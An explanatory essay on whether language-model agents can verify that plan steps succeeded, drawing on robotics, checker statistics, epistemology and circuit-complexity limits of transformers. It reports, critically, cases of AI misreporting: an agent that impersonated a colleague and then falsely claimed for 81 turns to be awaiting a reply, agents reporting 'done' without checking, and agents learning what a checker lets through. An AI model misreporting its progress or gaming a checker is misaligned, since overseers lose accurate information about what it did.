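# Whether language models can track world state well enough to verify subgoal completion

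## What it means to confirm that a step of a plan has succeeded

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers also build agents around these models. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by sending commands to a robot, a web browser or a company's software. It usually follows a plan, and most plans work only if each step succeeds before the next begins, so the system has to check after each step whether it worked. Roboticists were writing programs to do this in 1971, using hand-written logic instead of a language model.

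Suppose a household robot has to pack a gift. Its plan has five steps: open the basket, pick up the candle from the table, put the candle in the basket, close the lid, and carry the basket to the front door. The robot picks up the candle, but on the way to the basket the candle slips out of the gripper, falls onto the rug and rolls out of sight. No sensor registers the fall. The gripper opens over the basket as commanded, and the robot closes the lid, carries the empty basket to the door and reports that the job is done.

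The *world state* is the set of facts that hold in the environment at a given moment, such as that the lid is open, the candle is on the table, and the gripper is empty. An *action* changes some of those facts. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can work. For example, putting the candle in the basket requires an open lid and a candle in the gripper. Its *effects* are the facts it should make true or false. A *subgoal* is a condition on the world state that one step or stage of the plan must bring about, such as "the candle is in the basket", and *step verification* means deciding whether that condition now holds. *State tracking* is the broader task of working out the current world state from a starting state and the changes since then.

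Checking the goal can miss an action whose preconditions were not met. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) runs each plan through a program that keeps a list of facts and updates it after each action. In its gift-basket task, if a plan puts an object into the basket without opening it first, the goal can still count as partly satisfied, and only a separate error list shows that the plan was impossible to carry out. Subgoals can also be wrong. In a simulated kitchen task in *RegHarness* (2026), a robot's control program found nothing named "tomato sauce" and used a bottle instead. All eight steps passed their own checks, but the task failed because the sauce was in a can.

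A step can fail without any signal to the agent. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, sorts the outcomes of an action into success, clean failure (the action does not take effect and the agent learns of it) and silent failure (the action takes effect wrongly and no signal follows). In his office example, an agent is told to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line, and the editor overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In his tests, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did so, because they failed with an error when the text did not match.

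### Inferring, observing and testing

The easiest way to confirm a step is to infer its result from the list of actions. This means starting from the known state and applying each action's expected effects in turn: lid open, candle in gripper, candle in basket, lid closed, basket at the door. The gift then counts as packed. SayCan, an early system that had a language model choose a robot's next skill, similarly assumed that each skill succeeded. Its successor, Inner Monologue, added reports of success and failure.

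This kind of inference is sound only under strong assumptions. Weld's *Recent Advances in AI Planning* (1999) lists those of classical planning, including that actions have fixed effects, that nothing else changes the world, and that the agent knows everything relevant. The slipping candle violates the first. The second fails in an example from *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998), where somebody moves a block while a tower-building robot is not looking. Even an action that works may have effects that its description omits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*, a robot takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a robot that assumes everything else stayed put now has a false record.

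Better reasoning does not fix this, because the list of commands is the same whether or not the candle slips. Any procedure that uses only the list must return the same verdict for both runs, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

The right observation can distinguish the two runs. A photograph of the open basket would do so, but one taken a step later, with the lid down and the table bare, would fit both. Screenshots can have the same limitation. In *StructAgent* (2026), a system that operates a computer from screenshots, the checking model's instructions include a warning that a screenshot cannot prove what a saved file contains. Sensors can also be wrong, a possibility that Claßen and Delgrande (2021) include in their logic of action. Someone or something must also interpret the observation. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a language model acts as a *judge*, deciding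 whether the agent's recent actions achieved the subgoal. The agent then moves on, retries or replans based on the judge's verdict.

When no available observation shows whether a step has succeeded, an agent can act to find out, for example by lifting a lid, reopening a saved file, or querying a database. *What Sensing Tells Us* (McIlraith and Scherl, 2000) gives a formal theory of such tests, which combine actions that change the world with actions that only sense it. An agent can test whether an electrical outlet has power by plugging in a kettle and trying to boil water. Steam shows that the outlet works, but a lack of steam may mean a dead outlet or a broken kettle, so the test is only guaranteed to give an answer if steam appears. Tests can also do harm, so McIlraith and Scherl rule out checking a spark plug by making sparks when a gas leak is among the possible faults. Lifting a lid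 is safer, but the robot must remember to close it afterward.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX, a program that carried out plans for a wheeled robot. The planner, STRIPS, supplied each action's preconditions and effects as logical statements. Before every action, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan whose requirements it could prove from its current model of the world, and resumed from there. Fikes traces a scenario in which the robot must push three boxes together with a faulty model. The robot bumps into a box missing from the model, photographs it, adds it and tries again. When it fails to touch another box where the model places it, it photographs the area and corrects the entry. The corrected model shows that two of the boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX skips that push. Later the robot meets a closed door and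 plans a new route through two other doors. Because PLANEX proved each requirement from the model, its proofs were only as reliable as the information the bumpers and camera had supplied.

An agent can also fail to use evidence it already has. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of language-model agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

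### How a language model works

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The *context window* is the longest sequence the model can process at once. Text outside it doesn't directly influence the next token unless a program adds it back.

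Most current models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*, using the activations from the layer below for that token and earlier ones. The model makes its prediction from the top layer's activations. It therefore has to work out a fact such as where the candle is after thirty moves within this fixed amount of computation, unless it writes out its reasoning in a *chain of thought*. Each intermediate step it writes, such as "the candle is now in the gripper", joins the context, where later predictions can draw on it even if it is wrong.

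Wang and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The model affects anything beyond its own text through *tool calls*. It writes a command in an agreed format, and the harness runs the command and places the result in the context. The model therefore never observes the basket directly. It works from its instructions, the commands so far, their results, and its own earlier writing. If the gripper's controller returns "released" whether or not the gripper held anything, that result cannot help the model tell a packed basket from an empty one.

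### Scoring a checker

Suppose a checker judges 100 finished steps, of which 80 succeeded and 20 failed, and it accepts 76 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Its *false accept rate*, the share of failed steps that it accepts, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its *false reject rate*, the share of successful steps that it rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. It is right about 88 of the 100 steps, but a checker that accepted every step without examining it would be right about 80. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on successes (95%) and the accuracy on failures (60%). The result is 77.5% for the first checker and 50%, which is chance, for the one that accepts everything.

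Plain accuracy can also mislead when most of the test cases are bad. Althoubi built a checker for typed computer commands that tests, before a command runs, whether its syntax is valid and whether the program and options it names exist. It accepted 4.2% of the bad commands (false accepts) and rejected 10.0% of the good ones (false rejects), which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.93. Four fifths of the test commands were bad, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 80% on plain accuracy. A well-formed command may also fail to do what the task needs, so even a checker with an excellent score on this test would leave the step's success unverified.

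Some checkers return a score instead of a verdict, and their two error rates then depend on the chosen threshold. *AUROC*, which doesn't require a threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and chance is again 0.50. Suppose a failure detector gives two failed steps the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful steps 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed step has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one failed and one successful step, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUROC means that failed steps tend to score higher than successful ones, but an agent still needs a threshold before it can act on the scores.

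### How reliable a checker must be

If each step of a twenty-step plan has an independent 95% chance of success and nobody checks the steps, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured an error rate of 4.9% per step for GPT-6 Astra on an arithmetic task, forecast that it would complete 45% of sixteen-step chains, and saw it complete 51 of 100. *RoboVerify* (2026) applies the same rule to a robot recovering from a failure over several rounds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but that a single early mistake in a long task is rarely caught or reversed.

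Now add a checker, and let the agent repeat each step until the checker accepts it. Write *f* for the false accept rate, and assume for the moment that the checker never rejects a success. An attempt can then end in one of three ways. It succeeds and passes, with probability 0.95. It fails and passes anyway, with probability 0.05*f*. Or it fails and the checker rejects it, in which case the agent tries again and the odds start afresh. Every accepted step comes from one of the two passing cases, so the probability that an accepted step really succeeded is

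0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05*f*).

Raising this to the twentieth power gives the chance that the whole plan is sound.

| False accept rate | An accepted step is correct | All twenty steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 99.0% | 81% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 44% |
| 100% (no checking) | 95.0% | 36% |

A checker that misses half of all failures still raises the plan's chance of success from 36% to 59%. To reach 90%, the checker must miss no more than about one failure in ten.

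False rejects affect this calculation less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues prove the general version, in which a false reject rate *r* multiplies the 0.95 in both places by (1 − *r*). With *f* and *r* both at 10%, the twenty-step figure falls only from 90% to 89%, and the expected number of attempts rises from about 21 to about 23. A false reject mostly wastes work, provided that repeating the step does no harm.

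That proviso is one of several assumptions, most of which hold poorly in real tasks. The formula assumes that each retry begins from the original starting condition. But the candle under the table is no longer where the plan's second step expects it, and De Giacomo and colleagues note that a robot cannot undo its physical actions. Software often has the same problem. Wang and colleagues describe agents that can issue the same payment twice after a restore. After a false reject, the retry starts from a state in which the step has already succeeded, so retrying a payment can send it twice.

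The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same 95% chance of success, whatever happened before. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's errors were not spread evenly, with some points in the chain much more error-prone than others. If nineteen steps of the plan never fail and one always fails, the average error rate is still 5%, but no retry will ever succeed at the bad step, and the agent will keep trying until the checker wrongly accepts a failed attempt. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calculates that a checker with a false accept rate of 10% has a 41% chance of accepting at least one of five consecutive defective attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). It adds that the false accept rate may rise with each attempt if the agent is in effect learning what the checker lets through.

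Repeated attempts also cannot make up for a poor checker. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that models rewrote until they passed a set of tests. More attempts do not lower the chance that the tests pass a wrong program, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing cannot raise. In the formula above, this ceiling is the value for a single accepted step, and only a smaller *f* raises it.

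*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a company's evaluation of its own product, a system that edits a spreadsheet, recalculates it with separate software, compares the results with the request and corrects what looks wrong. The system caught only about 20% of the true errors and repaired about three quarters of those, with no observed damage to correct work. Dastidar measured these rates over whole tasks. If they held for single steps, they would raise a step's success rate from 95% to 95.75%, and a twenty-step plan's from 36% to 42%.

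## What knowing that a step succeeded requires

An agent that reports "done" after every step without checking catches no errors, but on a day when every step works, all its reports are true. Most people would still hesitate to say that the agent knew, for example, that a candle was in a basket, because it would have reported the same if the candle had rolled under a chair. Philosophers have long argued over what a true belief needs to count as knowledge, and their main proposals differ on whether this agent knows. Some of these proposals also translate into rates that engineers can measure. But all of them assume that the agent has beliefs, and whether language models do is disputed.

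### Shanahan on models and the systems around them

Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model, with no software around it, does not "really" know anything, because it only predicts the next token. In his view, when it completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", it has answered a question about which words usually follow which others, and it would be a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. The word "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody could know *that twinkle twinkle little*, since those words state no fact.

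Shanahan holds that something counts as a belief about the shared world only if its holder can update it on evidence from that world. When people say that somebody knows or believes something, they assume that the person can check it by looking, consulting a book or asking someone else. He grants that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

Shanahan then considers larger systems built around a model. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chat program has beliefs, but his answer for a simple one is still no. A program that regularly consults Wikipedia and corrects itself comes closer. Vision is of limited help, since a model trained on captioned images may report a dog in a picture because of a kennel, which often appears alongside dogs. In the robot system SayCan, a separate perception module estimates which of the language model's suggestions are feasible.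 If such a robot offers to bring a cup and then brings it, Shanahan allows a user to say that it knew a cup was there. He would be more hesitant to say that it understood the situation, because it can do so few things.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) discusses when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it needs fewer caveats as developers add vision, tools and a body. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he meant a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. In his example of the word's ordinary use, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. This is very close to step verification. A simple chatbot cannot check the pot, but an agent that can aim a camera or query a database can do something similar.

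The agent that always reports "done" may also have a camera but never use it, so being able to check is not enough. Whether a particular report amounts to knowledge depends on how the agent arrived at it.

### Justification, tracking and information

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, sets out to refute the definition that a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes P, and the person is justified in believing P. In his first counterexample, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's justified belief is therefore true, but it is not knowledge.

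The gift-packing robot could be in the same position. Suppose its gripper controller has worked for months and now returns "released", which gives the robot good reason to believe there is a candle in the basket. Its own candle has slipped onto the rug, but a child has already dropped a different one into the basket. The robot's belief is justified, but true only by luck.

Whether the always-"done" agent's reports are justified depends on what counts as justification. If a 95% success rate on past steps is enough, the reports are justified, and they can be knowledge when they are true. If justification requires evidence about the particular step, they are not justified. But the robot with the two candles had evidence about its particular step and still did not know.

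Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his 1981 book, drops justification and asks what the person would have believed in other circumstances. A person S knows that p when

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p,
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p, and
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers often call condition 3 *sensitivity* and condition 4 *adherence*. Both concern only situations close to the actual one, so the robot has to account for a slipping candle but need not rule out that the whole kitchen is a hallucination. Nozick describes a belief that meets all four conditions as tracking the truth.

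In the case of the two candles, the robot's belief fails sensitivity. If the child had not dropped a candle in, the basket would have been empty, but the robot would still have believed that there was a candle in it. Adherence deals with a case that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers report a dictator's death and later falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and keeps his true belief, but he would have lost it had he read them. A checker that abandons a correct verdict whenever a log contains a misleading warning fails adherence in the same way. The always-"done" agent satisfies adherence because it reports every success as a success, but it fails sensitivity because it also reports every failure as one.

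Baumann (2008) notes in *Is Knowledge Safe?* that the conditions apply relative to the method by which a person forms the belief. In a standard example, a grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. She nevertheless knows that he is well, because looking at him would have revealed an illness. Similarly, an agent that photographs the basket can know what is in it, even if it would have assumed success had the camera been broken. Anyone testing the agent should therefore score the steps it checked by photograph separately from the steps it assumed had succeeded.

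Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines knowledge as belief caused by information. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. The feature of the signal that carries the information must also be what causes the belief. If a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again, but you would have taken any knock for his, you do not know that he has arrived.

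If an agent reports "done" after every step, whether or not the step succeeded, its report doesn't change the probability of success. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that a step succeeded only if it raises that probability from below 1 to 1. The agent's report therefore doesn't carry that information, even if every step happens to succeed. The probability stays below 1 if steps sometimes fail, and it was already 1 if the receiver knew they couldn't.

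Dretske insists on a probability of 1 partly because signals pass through chains. In a robot, a force sensor might feed a controller, which writes a tool result, which a second model summarises. Suppose each of two links makes its message 91% likely to be true. If errors are independent and never cancel out, the final message is only about 83% likely to be true, so a chain can fall below a 90% threshold that each link meets. Few real instruments would reach 1 if every conceivable fault counted, so Dretske treats some faults, such as a voltmeter's spring behaving like putty, as excluded by stable background conditions. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but not one that ruined the general plan. The designer of a checker faces the same choice about which faults to ignore. Althoubi's example of an editor that overwrites the wrong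 lines and reports success involves a fault too common to ignore.

### Reliability and safety

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out the simplest form of reliabilism, which counts a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. An agent that always reports "done" does well by this standard. If 95% of steps succeed, 95% of its reports are true, and that share would rise in a kitchen where fewer steps failed.

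Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, adds the requirement that a reliable mechanism respond differently to incompatible states of the world. In his example, Henry drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look just like barns from the road. Goldman holds that Henry does not know it is a barn, because he could not have told it from a fake. With the same barn and the same eyesight in a district without fakes, he would have known, so whether he knows depends partly on his surroundings.

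Whether a checker's verdict counts as knowledge depends on its surroundings in the same way. Suppose an agent confirms that it has saved a file by looking for the message "Saved" on the screen. The message is good evidence if the program shows it only after writing the file, but poor evidence if the program shows it as soon as the user clicks. The agent may do the same thing in both cases but know that the file was saved only in the first. Goldman leaves open how to decide which alternatives a person must be able to rule out.

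The philosopher Ernest Sosa and others have proposed *safety* in place of sensitivity. Roughly, a belief is safe if it is true in nearly all the close situations in which the person holds it on the same basis. In Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. The person would have believed the same if the bag had snagged, so the belief is not sensitive. But it is safe, because bags hardly ever snag, and this fits the ordinary judgment that the person knows.

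The person at the chute infers the result of a step from the action alone, as the always-"done" agent does. By the safety standard, the always-"done" agent can therefore know that a step succeeded, provided its actions almost never fail. This standard is sensible for deciding which steps need no check, but it is less useful for judging a checker, because an engineer can make "done" safe by fitting a better gripper without changing the checker. The agent will still report success when the gripper does slip.

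### Measuring whether an agent tracks success

Suppose an agent carries out 200 steps in a month, and 190 succeed and 10 fail. The invented figures below compare the agent that always reports "done" with one that photographs each result before reporting.

| | Step succeeded | Step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Always-"done" agent reports "done" | 190 | 10 |
| Always-"done" agent reports "not done" | 0 | 0 |
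| Photographing agent reports "done" | 171 | 1 |
| Photographing agent reports "not done" | 19 | 9 |

The always-"done" agent judges 95% of the steps correctly without checking any of them, and the photographing agent only 90%. But the always-"done" agent accepts all ten failed steps, a false accept rate of 100%, while the photographing agent accepts one, a rate of 10%. Sensitivity concerns what the agent would have believed if the step had failed, and the false accept rate measures how often it believes that a failed step succeeded.

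Of the other conditions, adherence corresponds to the false reject rate in the table, which is zero for the always-"done" agent and 10% for the photographing one. Safety corresponds to the share of "done" reports that are true, which is 95% for the always-"done" agent and 171 out of 172, or 99.4%, for the photographing one. That share depends on how often steps fail as well as on the checker, so it can be high even when the false accept rate is 100%.

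Runs in which every step succeeds can't show whether an agent tracks success, because the false accept rate is the share of failed steps that are marked as successful. A checker with a false accept rate of 10% would catch *n* independent failures in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. So a checker must catch 29 failures without a miss before the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is under 10%. If one step in twenty fails, collecting that many failures takes about 580 steps on average. Staging failures is quicker, for example by removing the candle from the gripper.

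Staged failures are informative only if they resemble real ones. An overturned basket is easy to see on camera, so a checker tested on overturned baskets could score perfectly and still miss every candle that slips. Goldman left open which alternatives matter, and anyone designing the test faces the same problem in choosing which failures to include. An average can also hide which failures the checker misses. A false accept rate of 10% might mean that the checker misses one failure in ten of every kind, or that it misses every failure of one kind that makes up a tenth of the total. In the second case, it does not track success on any step where that kind of failure is the likely one.

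### Whether a model has beliefs

These tests compare what an agent reports with what happened, whereas the philosophers' conditions concern what it believes. The tests can still bear on belief if having a belief is a matter of behaviour. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, and its internal workings do not directly matter. The related view, *dispositionalism*, holds that an agent believes a claim if it is disposed to act as if the claim were true. On either view, a robot that closes the lid, carries the basket to the door and returns to the basket when someone asks for the candle plausibly believes that the candle is inside, even if it is actually under a chair.

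Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models meet such standards. One objection is that a model only produces text, but they answer that some models control robots and that much human action also consists of writing. They take more seriously the objection that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to credit the model with one settled set of goals and beliefs. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes write things it does not believe. An agent that reports "done" to please the user would still do so with a better camera. They conclude that models do represent the world internally, but that the evidence on whether they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive.

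Later work is more favourable to the view that agents have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires, because these agents store representations in ordinary language that their designers intend to function as beliefs and desires. The paper names one possible exception, psychofunctionalism, which ties mental states to how human psychology actually works. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines which entity in a language model would have the mind.

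Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model. They argue that training a model only to predict does not show that it fails to track truth. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. This argument counts against Shanahan's original statement that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. It matters less to his later point about how people should use the word "belief".

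They propose four conditions that an internal representation must meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** one method of reading it works across subjects, for example on both cities and numbers.
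- **Use:** the model relies on it when choosing what to write.

No single condition is enough. In earlier work, the two authors re-examined probes that another team had trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently relied on a feature that only coincided with truth in the original data.

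Use is the condition most relevant to a false "done". It requires the model's report to depend on its representation of the world state, which an experimenter can test by intervening on the activations. If altering the representation of "the candle is in the basket" never changes the report, the report does not depend on it. A model could therefore represent a failure accurately and still report success. Another model might make the same false report because it never represented the failure, and the two models would need different fixes.

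Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, which is exactly what state tracking requires. The standard rule, conditionalization, is that after learning E an agent's new probabilities should equal its old probabilities given E. Suppose the robot starts out 95% confident that the candle is in the basket. If the controller returns "released" equally often in both cases, that result should leave its confidence at 95%. Now the camera shows what looks like an empty basket, which happens 2% of the time when the candle is inside and 90% of the time when it is not. The robot's confidence should drop to

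(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.30.

An agent whose confidence stays at 95% after the photograph might have accurate and coherent beliefs about most other things, but it is not tracking the basket.

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the tester's definition of knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistency with everything that follows from a belief, but it did if knowledge is justified true belief, because it could give correct reasons. Fierro and colleagues consider five definitions, none of which is a tracking condition. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick, although his own chapter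 proposes tracking instead.

An agent that always reports "done", answers consistently and gives plausible reasons could meet most of the five definitions on a day when every step works. The clearest exception is the definition that requires the belief to come from a concern for truth. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers agreed with that definition, more than with any other. In the same survey, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists thought the language models of the time knew anything.

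### What depends on the model and what on the whole system

Coherence, uniformity and use are properties of the model, so a researcher can test them without a robot, by giving the model fixed text or images and examining its answers and activations. Tracking and information depend on the whole chain from the candle through the camera, the controller and the harness to the verdict. Accuracy can depend on the model alone or on the whole chain. Whether the model is right about the capital of France depends on the model, but whether it is right about where the candle is now also depends on what the sensors pick up.

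Poor sensors limit how accurately any model can verify a step. If a failed step and a successful one give the model identical input, its balanced accuracy on such steps is 50%, however it answers. In practice only some failures will look exactly like successes. If 30% of them do, and the model accepts every step that looks successful, its false accept rate is at least 30%.

The opposite fault occurs when the input contains enough evidence to tell success from failure but the model doesn't use it, as with the always-"done" agent and its camera. To find out which fault a system has, an engineer can give the model's exact input to a careful person. If that person can tell the failed steps from the successful ones, the fault lies in the model or its instructions. If not, the input may lack the evidence, and the system may need another sensor, a database query or some other test of the result.

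## What a transformer can track in one pass, and with written reasoning

A model can have all the evidence it needs and still get the world state wrong, because working out the state may take more sequential steps than the model has layers. In a single pass through its layers, which produces one token, a transformer does many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. A simple program that reads 1,000 actions updates its record 1,000 times. A transformer with 80 layers cannot make that many sequential updates in one pass, so it needs a shortcut.

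Some tasks have a shortcut. To find out whether a light that was initially off is on after 1,000 entries of "press" or "wait", a model only needs to count the presses, in any order, and check whether the total is odd. A more general method is to combine each pair of neighbouring actions into one, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,000 actions to one in ten rounds, and a million in twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a model's number of layers is fixed.

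### TC0 and NC1

Theorists study such limits with *Boolean circuits*, networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and study how size and depth grow with *n*. In both classes relevant here, size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

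*TC0* contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is the same for every *n*. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, each with any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply, divide and sort. In *NC1*, gates have at most two inputs, but depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, which is enough depth for merging in pairs. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not.

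William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer mostly computes weighted sums, and threshold circuits of constant depth can add *n* numbers, so a fixed stack of layers is also a circuit of constant depth. The proof allows the number of bits in each of the model's numbers to grow in proportion to log *n*. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter limit for models that use a fixed number of bits and round after every addition. These models can solve only problems in AC0, a class without threshold gates, so they cannot solve even the light switch problem at every input length.

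### The word problem for S5

Suppose five places hold objects A to E, and someone swaps the contents of places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| After swapping 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| After swapping 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| After swapping 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

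Object A ends in place 5. If the swap of 3 and 5 had come first, A would have ended in place 3, so counting the swaps of each kind is not enough. *S5* is the set of 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, together with the rule for combining them. Its *word problem* is to work out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of any length. In a common version, the task is only to decide whether every object ends up where it started.

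David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is *NC1-complete*. This means that it is in NC1, and that a simple constant-depth circuit can convert any instance of another NC1 problem into a list of shuffles that restores the original order exactly when the answer is yes.

The core of the proof is a way to build an AND gate from shuffles of five objects. Shuffle *a* moves every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front. Shuffle *b* moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. The gate does *a*, does *b*, undoes *a*, and then undoes *b*. If both shuffles are performed, every object ends in a new place. If either is skipped, the other is done and then undone, so every object ends where it started. So if "true" means performing a shuffle and "false" means skipping it, the four steps compute "*a* and *b*".

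The combined shuffle also cycles through all five places, so it can serve as an input to another gate of the same kind. Each level of gates makes the list four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of manageable length. This construction fails with light switches, because the order of flips makes no difference and the four moves always cancel. With only four objects, the moves do not always cancel at first, but they do once the construction is nested a few levels deep.

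If the constant-depth circuits in TC0 could solve S5, this translation would let them solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve S5 at every length in one pass.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same problem arises in more familiar tasks. One is tracking a list as lines of Python swap two entries at a time. Another is following a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and trade coins in pairs. They also build a chess position with a black rook and four black queens in a row. Six black moves swap two of these pieces, while White moves a piece back and forth between two squares. Working out the board from such moves is therefore as hard as the S5 problem, at least when the notation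 gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which seems to have still been unproved in November 2026. That month Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that this algebraic result does not carry over to circuits of logic gates and supplies no technique strong enough to separate the traditional complexity classes.

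The theorem also concerns lists of unlimited length, whereas every real model has a limited context window. It does not rule out a model that solves S5 for every list that fits, and it gives no length at which a particular model should start to fail. It also does not apply if the number of layers can grow with the input, and that growth can be slow. If each round of merging took two layers, forty layers would be enough for a million shuffles. Running the same layers repeatedly can also take a model beyond TC0.

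### Architectures that carry a state

A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) seems better suited to state tracking. It reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next, so the number of consecutive updates grows with the length of the input. One layer can solve S5 by keeping the current arrangement in the state. But RNNs are slow to train, because each update must be computed before the next can start.

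*State-space models* such as S4 and Mamba keep the running state but simplify the update to

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is the state after token *i*, *x*ᵢ is the token's input, and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices. Since the update is linear, the final state is a sum in which each earlier input is multiplied by all the *A* matrices that came after it. Hardware can compute such sums in parallel, so training is fast.

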